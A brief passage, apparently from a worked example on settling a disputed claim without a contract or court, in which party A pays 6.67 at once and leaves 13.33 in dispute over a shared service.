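Without a contract or a court, the parties can still settle part of the claim if they agree on which references are defensible. In the shared service, A could pay 6.67 immediately, leaving 13.33 in dispute.
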